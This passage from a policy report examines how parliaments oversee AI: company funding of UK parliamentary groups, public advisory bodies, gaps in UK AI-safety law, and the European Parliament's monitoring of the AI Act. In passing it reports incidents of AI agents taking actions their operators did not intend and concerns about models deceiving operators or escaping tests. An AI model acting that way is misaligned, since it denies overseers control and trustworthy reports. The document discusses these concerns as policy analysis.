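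The group's 2026 programme has no evidence session devoted to cybersecurity, although a September session on geopolitics was to cover defence and national resilience. The group plans to return to national security in September 2027, a long wait given how quickly AI models improved at hacking during 2026.

### PICTFOR

The Parliamentary Internet, Communications and Technology Forum (PICTFOR) is an older APPG with a wider subject. The communications firm Lodestone Communications runs its secretariat. Companies pay the group directly, usually £6,000 at a time. Parallel Parliament's *Internet, Communications and Technology APPG* (2025) itemises the payments back to 2015. They total £143,200 in 2023 and £59,100 in 2024, when a general election interrupted the group's work. Google, Facebook, Amazon, TikTok, BT and BAE Systems have all paid. These entries are more useful than the AI group's single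 band for 19 organisations because they show what each company gave and when.

They also show that Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, made nine payments to PICTFOR, totalling £74,400, between March 2015 and January 2021. For much of that period, British politicians argued over whether Huawei's equipment was a security risk. In July 2020, a month after two of the payments, ministers ordered phone companies to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

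PICTFOR held an event on cybersecurity in the House of Lords in May 2024. A speaker from techUK, a trade association that had paid the group three times between 2016 and 2018, argued that national security bodies should involve industry early when they set requirements for new technology. Adam Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, asked whether the main threat to Britain was AI or adversaries exploiting basic weaknesses that should already have been fixed. He said he was often surprised by how many of the basics the government could not manage, although PICTFOR notes that the British and American governments provide most of his organisation's funding.

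Some of PICTFOR's members also have power elsewhere in Parliament. Its chair, Caroline Dinenage, also chairs a Commons select committee, as does Chi Onwurah, a vice-chair of the group until January 2024. Companies cannot pay for a place at a select committee hearing, but through PICTFOR they can get to know the people who decide what these committees investigate.

### What the rules ban and what they allow

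Concern about this kind of access prompted the 2023 rules on APPGs, which existing groups had to follow by 31 March 2024. The Committee on Standards inquiry that led to the rules also examined how little the public could find out about who was paying for the groups. It did not try to measure whether funded groups reach different conclusions from others.

The ban on secretariats from foreign governments does not stop those governments from paying for other things. The Taipei Representative Office, which acts as Taiwan's embassy, paid for a reception for the British-Taiwanese group in February 2026 and another in May. The ban alone would not have stopped Huawei's payments to PICTFOR either, because Huawei is a company.

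For companies, wherever they are based, the rules rely mainly on disclosure. A company may pay for a group's staff, supply its witnesses and sit on its advisory board. The group must value the staff time it receives, name the secretariat and register most changes within 28 days. A form published by Policy Connect (2026), a think tank that runs several groups, lists the staff time for the parliamentary health group at just over £100,000, so the AI group's secretariat is not unusually expensive. Groups can also accept cash. In April 2026 the group on AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the UK and the US, received £25,000 each from the defence contractors Babcock and BAE Systems.

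Tighter rules can also help the organisations they were meant to restrain. A consultancy with several paying clients can spare someone to find 20 members, keep the minutes and file the forms, but a small charity may have to give up. PoliticsHome reported in 2024 that charities were having trouble with the rules.

### R Street's group in Washington

The US has no equivalent register for working groups run by think tanks. In September 2023 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, announced a six-month working group on AI and cybersecurity. Many AI groups were starting at the time, but CyberScoop's *New working group to probe AI risks and applications* (2023) singled this one out because it dealt only with the overlap between AI and cybersecurity.

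The R Street Institute published the names of all 15 participants. Six were "advisory", of whom three came from companies (Google, Palo Alto Networks and Shift5) and three worked for members or committees of Congress. The nine full members included three R Street staff, an officer of a software trade association, and people from universities, the Army Cyber Institute and civil society groups. The group planned to meet monthly at first, then produce written reports and hold public and private briefings. It aimed to produce recommendations for policymakers (R Street Institute).

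The arrangement let congressional aides question security specialists without a formal hearing, and it let the companies learn what worried the aides. One aide was the legislative director for Jay Obernolte, who became chair of the House AI task force five months later. R Street was open about who took part, and labelling the companies as advisers gave readers some warning of their role. But the briefings were private, so outsiders could not check what each company had argued for.

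### Whether the money changes the conclusions

Legislators need information that companies have. Security firms see attacks as they happen, and AI developers know things about their models that nobody else knows. Two of the most useful facts at the House hearing in June 2026 came from Google and Anthropic, and a group that refused to hear from companies would not have learned them.

The same companies also have a stake in what legislators decide. A security firm benefits if a group concludes that businesses should spend more on security, and a developer benefits if voluntary commitments seem to be enough. A bigger risk than a witness lying is that nobody present will have a reason to ask questions that are awkward for the companies.

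The June 2025 witness list, the composition of the advisory board and the meeting with Bhatti are good evidence that money goes together with access. The evidence that money changes what a group concludes is weak. Companies may prefer to fund groups whose members already agree with them, and Deloitte's specialist on trustworthy AI would have been a reasonable witness on privacy even if Deloitte had paid nothing. The summary of Kleinman's evidence was softer than her testimony, which suggests some influence, but anyone who condenses five speakers into two pages of action points will lose the sharpest remarks. A publicly funded secretariat might also have left out her call for binding rules.

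A better test would be to compare reports by company-funded and independent groups that had heard similar evidence, or to follow one report from first draft to publication and see who asked for which changes. Influence over the agenda would be even harder to detect, because a subject that never reaches the programme doesn't appear in any draft. For now, readers can reasonably treat an APPG report as a record of what its witnesses said, but should check who funded it before relying on its recommendations.

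### Advice from public bodies

Public research services can supply much of the expertise that groups get from companies, though they will not run a group's meetings. In the US, the Congressional Research Service has about 600 staff and confidentially answers questions from any member or committee, so a caucus with no budget can use the service through its members. The service explains policy options but does not recommend any.

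The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, is several times larger and does make recommendations. It has a legal right to see agencies' records, which no caucus has. In 2019 it set up a team for science and technology assessment. But the GAO gives priority to work that a law requires or committee leaders request, so an informal group may have to persuade a committee chair to ask on its behalf.

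Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment, created by law in 1972, which studied new technologies in depth and set out the choices open to legislators. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. In its last years the office had roughly 140 permanent staff and a budget of just over $20 million a year. Its work on computer security included a 1994 report on information security and privacy in networks.

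The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 were looking for cuts, and they ended the office's funding that September. Critics thought the office was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some believed it favoured Democrats. Its defenders replied that the bipartisan board guarded against bias and that the studies had saved far more than they cost. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office just by funding it, but a 2019 attempt in the House to do so failed. Speed would also be a problem for a revived office.

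Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) works on a smaller scale. Its advisers, helped by doctoral students on short fellowships, write briefings for both Houses and have outside experts review them. They also interview people in industry, but POST's staff decide how much weight to give each view, and no company pays for the briefing. A board of parliamentarians and scientists approves the subjects, so an APPG cannot order a briefing on its own. An MP who chairs an APPG can also ask the House of Commons Library, which provides impartial research to members.

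POST belongs to a European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, founded in 1990, whose members organise the work in different ways. The German parliament contracts a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its office. France's office consists of 18 legislators from each chamber, who write the reports themselves with help from parliamentary staff. Sharing work through the network saves each office from starting afresh on a technology that is much the same in every country, although the laws and agencies that deal with it differ.

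Ireland's government set up an AI Advisory Council in January 2024, with members from universities, business and other fields, to give ministers independent advice. The Irish parliament's AI committee can invite council members to give evidence. But ministers appoint the council and are its main audience, so the committee needs its own advisers if it wants to test what the government has been told.

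## What these groups can and cannot oversee

Good advisers can help a group only with the parts of AI it has access to. That access depends mainly on who holds the information and whether they answer to the legislature. A British committee can find out what a ministry paid for a chatbot and who approved the contract, but it has almost no way to learn what an unreleased model did on its developer's own computers.

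### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished between "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by inspecting some of an agency's work through hearings, visits and documents, whether or not anyone has complained about it. In fire alarm oversight, they leave most of the monitoring to citizens, companies and campaign groups. Legislators give these groups rights to see information and challenge the agency's decisions, and step in when somebody complains.

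The two political scientists were answering a common charge that Congress neglected oversight. They argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms to patrols, because patrols use up members' time on agencies that are mostly doing what they should, whereas an alarm leads members to a problem that some voters already care about. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, weakened the charge further with new data showing that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

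How much legislators learn either way is less certain. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes some scholars as assuming that officials would use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounted to giving it away, and others as assuming that oversight was enough to prevent this. The worry about being misled applies even more to AI developers, who know more about their models than any official does.

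Routine inspection of an AI system requires people who can test it and access to the model or to records of what it did. Inspections must also be repeated often, because new models soon supersede the ones inspected. Few parliaments employ anyone who could do this work, so in practice legislators have to rely on an auditor, a regulator or a testing institute to do it.

People can raise the alarm only if they notice the harm, realise that AI played a part in it and can safely complain to someone. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people often do not know when an organisation is using AI in a way that affects them. One of its examples was software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker flagged this way may blame a manager rather than the software. Victims of a cyberattack are more likely to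 notice that something is wrong, but may not be able to tell whether the attacker used AI. If a model misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, the developer's employees may be the only people who can raise the alarm.

Legislators who wait for complaints also act late. This is acceptable for a badly designed benefits chatbot, which the ministry can correct, but not for a dangerous model whose developer has published the weights, since anyone may have kept a copy.

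An APPG or a congressional caucus is much better suited to responding to reported problems than to looking for them through routine inspections. It has no inspectors, but it can easily listen to people who have seen something go wrong and pass their complaints to a committee with formal powers. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus's plan to brief members after serious incidents is oversight of this kind.

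### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the parts of AI that a legislature can oversee from those it can only discuss:

- Does someone have to answer to the legislature for it?
- Do records exist of what happened?
- Can an outsider check those records, or the system itself?
- Can the legislature do something about what it finds, for example by cutting a budget, changing a rule or making a minister explain?

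The table lists answers to these questions for the UK at the start of December 2026. The answers are judgements about current practice, and a new law could change several of them.

| | Someone answers for it | Records exist | An outsider can check | The legislature can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government use and purchase of AI** | Yes, ministers and senior officials | Mostly, though lists of AI uses may be incomplete | Yes, the public auditor | Yes, through budgets, laws and questions to ministers |
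| **Cyber defence of public services** | Yes, ministers | Yes, many of them secret | Partly | Yes, by the same means |
| **Testing institutes and regulators** | Yes, ministers or the heads of the bodies | Yes, some of them confidential to companies | Partly | Yes, by changing their powers or money |
| **Company safety promises** | No, though companies may agree to appear | Partly, in what companies publish | Only as far as a company allows | Disputed |
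| **Models used only inside a company** | No | Yes, but the company holds them | Only if the company agrees | Not without a new law |
| **Open-weight models from abroad** | No | The developer holds most of them | Yes, by testing the published model | Hardly, because nobody can recall the copies |
| **Military and intelligence use** | Yes, ministers | Yes, mostly secret | Partly, through members and staff with access to secrets | Partly, since ministers can withhold information |

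The rows about companies would look better in the United States, where a committee's majority can subpoena most of the developers.

### Government use of AI

A legislature can oversee government use of AI with the methods it applies to other public spending. A minister answers for each department. Contracts and payments leave records, and public auditors have a legal right to see them. If auditors find problems, legislators can question the minister, refuse funding or change the law.

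Australia's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which has members from both chambers and several parties, reported in February 2025 on how public bodies use and govern AI. It recommended a joint committee on AI with a watchdog role. Parliament set one up in August 2026, after an election, and gave it a broader role than that.

The Australian government meanwhile tightened the rules for its own agencies. From September 2024, most of them had to name an official responsible for AI and publish a statement on how they used it. A revised policy in December 2025 also required internal registers of AI uses. The government made the 2024 rules before the committee reported, so the committee deserves at most part of the credit.

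Norway's Auditor General chose to examine AI in central government and, in a 2024 report, criticised weak coordination between agencies. The parliament, the Storting, then took up the report, which obliged the responsible minister to deal with it. In 2025 the government announced AI Norway, a unit within its digitalisation agency that is meant to help public bodies and companies use AI responsibly. Norway was also preparing to apply the EU's AI Act, which may have been a stronger reason for creating the unit than the report.

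Legislators in these two countries needed to know which agencies used AI, who was responsible for it and whether anyone had assessed the risks, but not how a neural network works. Auditors have asked similar questions about computer systems for decades. A cross-party group with no staff can also read an audit report and ask a year later what has changed.

Government departments' records of their AI systems can be poor. The Joint Committee on Human Rights described British law on AI as patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It had heard about the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about face scanning in public places without consent. An auditor can examine such a system once somebody has identified it, but a department that keeps no full list of its AI systems may not be able to identify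 the others.

Cyber defence is harder to oversee because publishing the details can help an attacker. In late November 2026 someone attacked the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the select committee chairs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

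The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules. Until it decides, ministers will be asking private operators to meet a standard that may not apply to the department that pays people's pensions. Without seeing anything secret, members can ask ministers when the review of departments will finish, how many departments fell short and when those departments will have fixed the problems.

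### Models used only inside a company

Companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. These models are the hardest part of AI for a legislature to oversee, because no minister runs them or answers for what they do. The developer keeps logs, but outsiders see only what it chooses to show. No British authority can order it to stop using a model on its own premises on the ground that the model is unsafe.

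This mattered less when the main risks came from what customers did with a finished product. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to Burnham that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The institute was highly uncertain how far the process would go, but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The prime minister read out these passages at a session transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

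The letter is useful evidence, and Parliament got it within a day. But MPs heard about the companies' internal work when the prime minister read out the institute's letter, and the institute sees such work only if the companies agree. MPs could not examine the models or the records behind the institute's judgement.

A legislature can get an independent account of what a foreign open-weight model can do, because anyone with enough computing power can test one, as AISI and its American counterpart did with Kimi K3. But it has little chance of controlling who uses the model, since the developer is outside the country and nobody can withdraw the model after release.

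### Seeing companies through the executive

The main limit on parliamentary oversight of AI companies is that legislators get most of their information about them from the executive. If the government has no right to certain information, a minister cannot be sure of having it when Parliament asks. A committee can summon witnesses or demand papers directly, but those powers do not work well against a company based abroad, such as in California.

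*AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter published by the House of Commons, shows the difference between overseeing a public body and overseeing a company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent it on 4 September 2026 to Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI. Half of it concerned the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. Onwurah asked what assessment of conflicts of interest had taken place and what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. Ministers could get answers to these questions because they are responsible for ARIA.

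The rest of the letter was about OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. Onwurah could ask only what the government thought of the incident, what developers had to report, what ministers had discussed with them and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She could not expect Narayan to know independently what had gone wrong inside OpenAI.

Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the House about incidents that summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. The statement put the government's understanding on the record, but it could cover only disclosed incidents, so MPs could not use it to judge how many others there had been.

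Members face the same limit when they ask about companies' decisions. On 30 November David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked the foreign secretary whether he had talked to his American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. He also asked about proposals to let the US government halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. Chris Elmore, a junior minister, replied on 3 December that the two countries talked regularly about AI, that G7 foreign ministers had discussed it in November, and that AISI "maintains strong relationships with frontier AI developers, including Anthropic" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He did not say whether anyone had discussed the pause or the proposed powers.

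### What AISI sees, and on whose terms

AISI's work depends on those relationships because no law gives it a right to test a model. When the institute began work in November 2023, leading companies had just agreed at a summit in Britain to let governments test their models before release. But in 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

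Access improved after that. In October 2025, Narayan said that AISI had tested more than 30 models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, both before and after release. He was responding to an MP's request for an assessment of making such tests compulsory (Parallel Parliament). The following year, a minister told the Commons that the institute was one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including work on Anthropic's Mythos (Westminster Brief).

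In April 2026 a member asked ministers about requiring independent safety assessments of AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan defended the arrangement, replying that Britain preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use", so a health regulator, for example, would deal with AI in hospitals. He described AISI's role as building evidence to inform the government, according to Parallel Parliament. Regulating at the point of use is reasonable for a diagnostic tool, but it works less well for a model that can attack many kinds of organisation, or that causes harm before any customer has used it.

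There is a practical case for keeping cooperation voluntary. AISI depends on developers, most of them abroad, for early access and technical help. A company that regards the institute as a regulator may share only what the law requires. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading "a delicate path" between its usefulness to the government and louder calls for regulation. A legal right of access could also be hard to enforce against a developer with few staff or sales in Britain.

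The weakness is that a company can reduce its cooperation when the government most needs it. A developer with a troubling result and a competitor about to launch has more reason to delay a test than one with a routine product. AISI's record of more than 30 tests shows that cooperation has usually worked, but it cannot show what would happen in that case.

### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

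In *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published on 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. It had heard from companies, former employees and officials. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. The committee called AISI "invaluable" and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind its work, but concluded that this cooperation could not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety.

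The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access separately from the lack of independent verification. With access, officials can run their own tests on a model. Verification means checking what a company claims about its safety work, including claims about its staff, security and internal procedures that can't be confirmed by questioning the model. Questioning Burnham on 30 November, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies may have good reasons to redact, such as protecting security details or trade secrets, but readers have to trust the company about what it removed unless a public body can read the full version.

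Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. This would give them better access to the evidence, but they would need a secure right to report bad news and an employer other than the company.

The lack of mandatory incident reporting affects Parliament most directly, because without reports neither ministers nor members know how often things go wrong. The 24-hour rule in the cyber bill would only partly help, because it deals with serious attacks on the organisations the bill covers. It is unclear whether a developer would have to report its own model for escaping a test or deceiving its operators. A reporting law would have to define such events and protect sensitive details, but ministers could still publish the number of incidents, how serious they were and how long developers took to report them. A cross-party group could then follow those figures from year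 to year.

The government also lacks **the power to restrict or halt deployment**. If AISI found a model unsafe and the developer disagreed, the developer would decide whether to release it. Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Mythos Preview in April, but a competitor with a similar model could have chosen differently. A power to stop a release would be hard to use well, because ministers would need convincing evidence, a way to act quickly and an appeal process for the company. They could probably keep a product off the British market, but they could not stop an American company from using it in the United States.

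Three other gaps concern what developers must do before the public can use a model. The committee found **insufficient controls on training, containment and use inside the company**, where Parliament can see least. It noted that developers do not have to produce **evidence of safety before release**. Requiring this evidence would move much of the work from the government to developers, who would have to make a case for their models instead of waiting for an official to find a fault. The committee also wanted stronger **safeguards for irreversible release**, meaning the publication of a model's weights. It pointed out that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt but difficult to control afterwards. A British rule could therefore bind companies in Britain without stopping the widespread use of models released elsewhere.

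The committee's first gap is that the government has not decided which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement over what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Without a threshold, AISI can report that a model took over a simulated network but cannot say that the model failed. Parliament also has no agreed standard for judging a minister who allowed the model's release.

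The last two gaps concern people outside government. The committee found **liability and redress** inadequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had made a similar complaint in September, saying that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less able to spot a risk or prevent the harm. **Protection for whistleblowers** comes last on the list, but it could be among the most useful changes for a legislature, because employees may be the only people able to warn of problems with a model that never leaves the company.

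Several of these powers would be of little use alone. A minister needs access to a model to know when to halt its release, and a minister without the power to halt it can only ask the company to wait. More broadly, the committee proposed combining targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention, and warned that each had limits if the government pursued it by itself.

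New powers for the executive would also give Parliament more to oversee. A regulator with a right to inspect models would keep records of its inspections, and its head would have to explain to a committee why it had acted or failed to act. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, could study its work. Members would still need a way to handle secret findings, since governments do not always share the information they have a right to obtain.

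### Pressure without powers

A legislature can embarrass a company over its safety promises but cannot force it to act, so people dispute whether it can do anything about them. Several developers made safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. When a member asked in July 2025 how the government would make sure they kept them, a minister replied that "we expect all signatories" to stand by the agreements and that AISI was discussing the matter with the major developers, but she named no penalty (Parallel Parliament). The answer in the table would be "no" if the question were only about legal power.

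Supporters of public hearings can reply that large companies care about their reputations and would rather explain themselves than appear to be hiding. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee deliberately used this concern in September 2026, when it published its invitations to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic along with some of the questions it might ask (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). A company that stayed away would have left those questions unanswered in public. They included whether pre-release safety testing should be a legal requirement and whether the companies accepted compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by models and signs that human control was failing.

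At the hearing on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, and members put that evidence to the four companies immediately afterwards. Koopman (2026) published an account by mid-afternoon, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. Hearing the former employees first was a sensible substitute for access to documents, because they could tell members what to ask about and the companies had little time to prepare a reply.

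The clearest result was an admission by senior officials, reported by Byrne, that ministers had still not decided how or when to act. Byrne also said the companies were in "disarray" over what rules they wanted. He had learned less from a letter three weeks earlier, on 23 September, in which Narayan (2026) told him that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Officials found it harder to give such a general answer when questioned in public.

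There is less evidence that the hearing changed what any company does. Burnham said in November that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. But companies had other reasons to say so after a summer of incidents, and supporting regulation in general commits them to very little. Pressure from a hearing also depends on public attention, which was unusually high that autumn. Such pressure works best on companies that want British customers and good relations with the government, and may have no effect on a foreign developer that publishes a model and never comes to London.

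A committee can make the pressure last longer by keeping a record of what companies promised. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to track commitments, return to unanswered questions and test companies' accounts against independent evidence. An informal group could keep a similar public list without any legal powers. The list would show when a company had dropped a promise or missed a deadline, but the group would usually have to take the company's word that it had kept promises about what happens inside the company.

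## Watching over a law in force: the European Parliament's working group

Members of the European Parliament can judge AI companies against a law, the EU's AI Act, while British MPs mostly have to judge them against the companies' voluntary promises. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages over several years.

Overseeing an existing law involves narrower questions than advising on a future one, when members have to guess at the law's effects and persuade colleagues that it is needed. Once a law is in force, members know when each duty applies and which office is responsible for it, and they can compare every guideline the office writes with the text they voted for. But the law also limits what they look at. The AI Act does not cover military systems, for example, so a group that monitors the Act has no obvious reason to discuss them.

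### What the Act requires of the most capable models

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for high-risk ones, which national authorities mostly enforce. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the use of their models for cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information about a model, demand access to it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*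 (2026).

### How two committees set up the group

In July 2024, the Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties, which had led its negotiations on the Act, agreed to monitor the law together. Members were concerned about how openly the Commission was staffing the AI Office and what part civil society would play, according to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*. The Parliament already had similar groups for its laws on online platforms and on the market power of large technology companies. CAIDP's *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group to Oversee Implementation* quotes a press report that their purpose was to "maintain pressure on the European Commission".

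The committees' coordinators, who manage each political group's work on a committee, made the formal decision. When the civil liberties coordinators approved the group on 14 October, Bertuzzi (2024) named Sophie Wilmès, a former Belgian prime minister, as the favourite for one of the two co-chairs. Two days later the post went to Michael McNamara, a first-term Irish member. Renew Europe, the liberal group to which both belong, had chosen him at an internal meeting (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament’s AI working group*).

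The other co-chair is Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), who was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. He knows what the Parliament meant by each provision, but he also has a personal stake in the law's success. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest political group, holds neither post, although one of its members chairs the working group on market power.

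Euronews (2024) reported that the legal affairs committee asked to join before the group had formally started. Members of that committee now attend, as do members of the industry and culture committees. The group meets monthly and has heard from the AI Office, data protection authorities, standards bodies, companies, consumer representatives and campaigners.

Most of this happens in private, as Kroet (2024) expected in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* when the group began. The co-chairs then report to their committees in public. The European Parliament lists recordings of nine such reports between January 2025 and February 2026. Outsiders hear only the co-chairs' version of each meeting, but other committee members can question the co-chairs about it.

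### Codes, guidelines and a moving deadline

One of the group's first requests concerned the code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts were drafting for the Commission. On 12 December 2024 Benifei told the internal market committee that the group wanted developers to have an independent expert assess their systemic risks and the measures they were taking to address them. Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* describes this as a request for the second draft. The final code, published in July 2025, requires qualified outsiders to help evaluate the most advanced models.

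The group got what it asked for, but its request may not have been the reason, since the Act itself mentions outside evaluation and the drafters already had grounds to include it. Members were also unhappy with other parts of the code. In February 2025 Benifei reported "serious concerns" about how much developers would reveal about their training data, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that the co-chairs welcomed the final text as a compromise but worried about how companies would apply it.

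Deadlines gave the group a firmer basis for complaint, because anyone could see that the Commission was late without technical knowledge or access to secret documents. The Act's bans were due to take effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission had to publish guidelines explaining what they covered. Six days before the deadline, it had still not published them. Stieffatre, in *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*, recorded that Benifei told the committee the drafting was "not transparent" and that members could not see the latest version.

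The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI, spoke to the group on 4 March 2026. He said that before the bans took effect he had asked the institutions to look for prohibited uses, stop them and report back. None reported any. He had also surveyed their potentially high-risk systems and found most of them in employment and in security and justice. *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026) describes the survey as voluntary. Both exercises relied on the institutions to report their own AI use accurately, so the absence of reported violations is only weak evidence that there were none. The group can now ask him what his own inspections have found.

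On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, presented it to the group on 4 February 2026. At the same meeting, the group heard from the drafters of a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. The full Parliament gave the amendments its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments postponed some obligations, removed overlapping rules on machinery and banned tools that make fake nude images of people.

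The working group discussed the omnibus but had no vote on it. McNamara, however, was also the Parliament's rapporteur for the omnibus, the member who leads its work on a proposal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He could use what the group had learned about problems with the Act to help fix them. But he was also negotiating over deadlines that he was supposed to hold the Commission to, and the Parliament can hardly criticise the Commission for a delay it has agreed to.

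### The April 2026 meeting with national parliaments

Much of the Act depends on national governments, which the European Parliament does not oversee. The group therefore invited members of national parliaments to two exchanges. The first, in December 2025, was held in private, according to *Subject files*, a copy of a Parliament web page. The second took place in Brussels on 15 April 2026, as part of two "AI days" for national parliaments. Dieter Keuten, who represented the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, wrote a detailed account for his colleagues.

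The meeting was about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision before selling it. They are unrelated to the sandboxes that contain AI agents during security tests. Keuten told attendees that in Belgium the term was still mostly a buzzword and that politicians had done little more than promise to study the idea.

Benifei said that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had named an authority as their central contact point under the Act, although they had been required to do so since August 2025. Germany and Lithuania had each chosen a single authority, while Ireland and Spain were dividing the work among several. Austria and Croatia had named none. Benifei said that governments sometimes made these choices without enough parliamentary scrutiny, and he asked the visitors whether their regulators had enough money and independence.

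The answers were uneven. A Lithuanian member described a working system of legal help and training for companies. A Portuguese member said his country had given the job to its telecoms regulator, which did not yet have the expertise. An Italian member admitted that members of parliament could not always easily find out how far their own country had got. A Polish member wanted national parliaments to receive regular reports on the sandboxes.

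Participants in the exchange also disagreed about national laws. A French member described a bill, already passed by the French Senate, that would have courts presume in some circumstances that an AI company had used a copyrighted work. Benifei objected that such national rules would split up the European market. *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026) records no joint conclusions. But the visitors could raise the figure of eight out of 27 with their own ministers, who were responsible for the delay, and an Irish or Belgian member can demand an explanation from a minister in a way that Benifei and McNamara cannot.

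The meeting took place eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Keuten's account does not mention the model. Sandboxes were on the agenda because the original deadline for setting them up was that August.

### The Mythos debates of May 2026

The Parliament's internal market committee also debated the cybersecurity risks of models such as Mythos on 6 May. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. That September, the company gave the Australian Senate the same reason. European Parliament committees can invite a company but cannot order it to come.

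Members from several groups doubted that EU law was adequate. Leïla Chaibi of The Left asked whether it could deal with freely available models that might match Mythos within a year. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, wanted to bring forward the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of software and connected devices to design their products securely and fix flaws. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of Renew, asked for guidance to help companies remove old software, since "that's where hackers live".

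The Commission disagreed that the law was inadequate. Despina Spanou, one of its senior officials, said the existing framework was "designed to be future-proof" and the task was to implement it properly. Sioli pointed to the powers her office would gain in August. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* does not report either of them promising a new plan.

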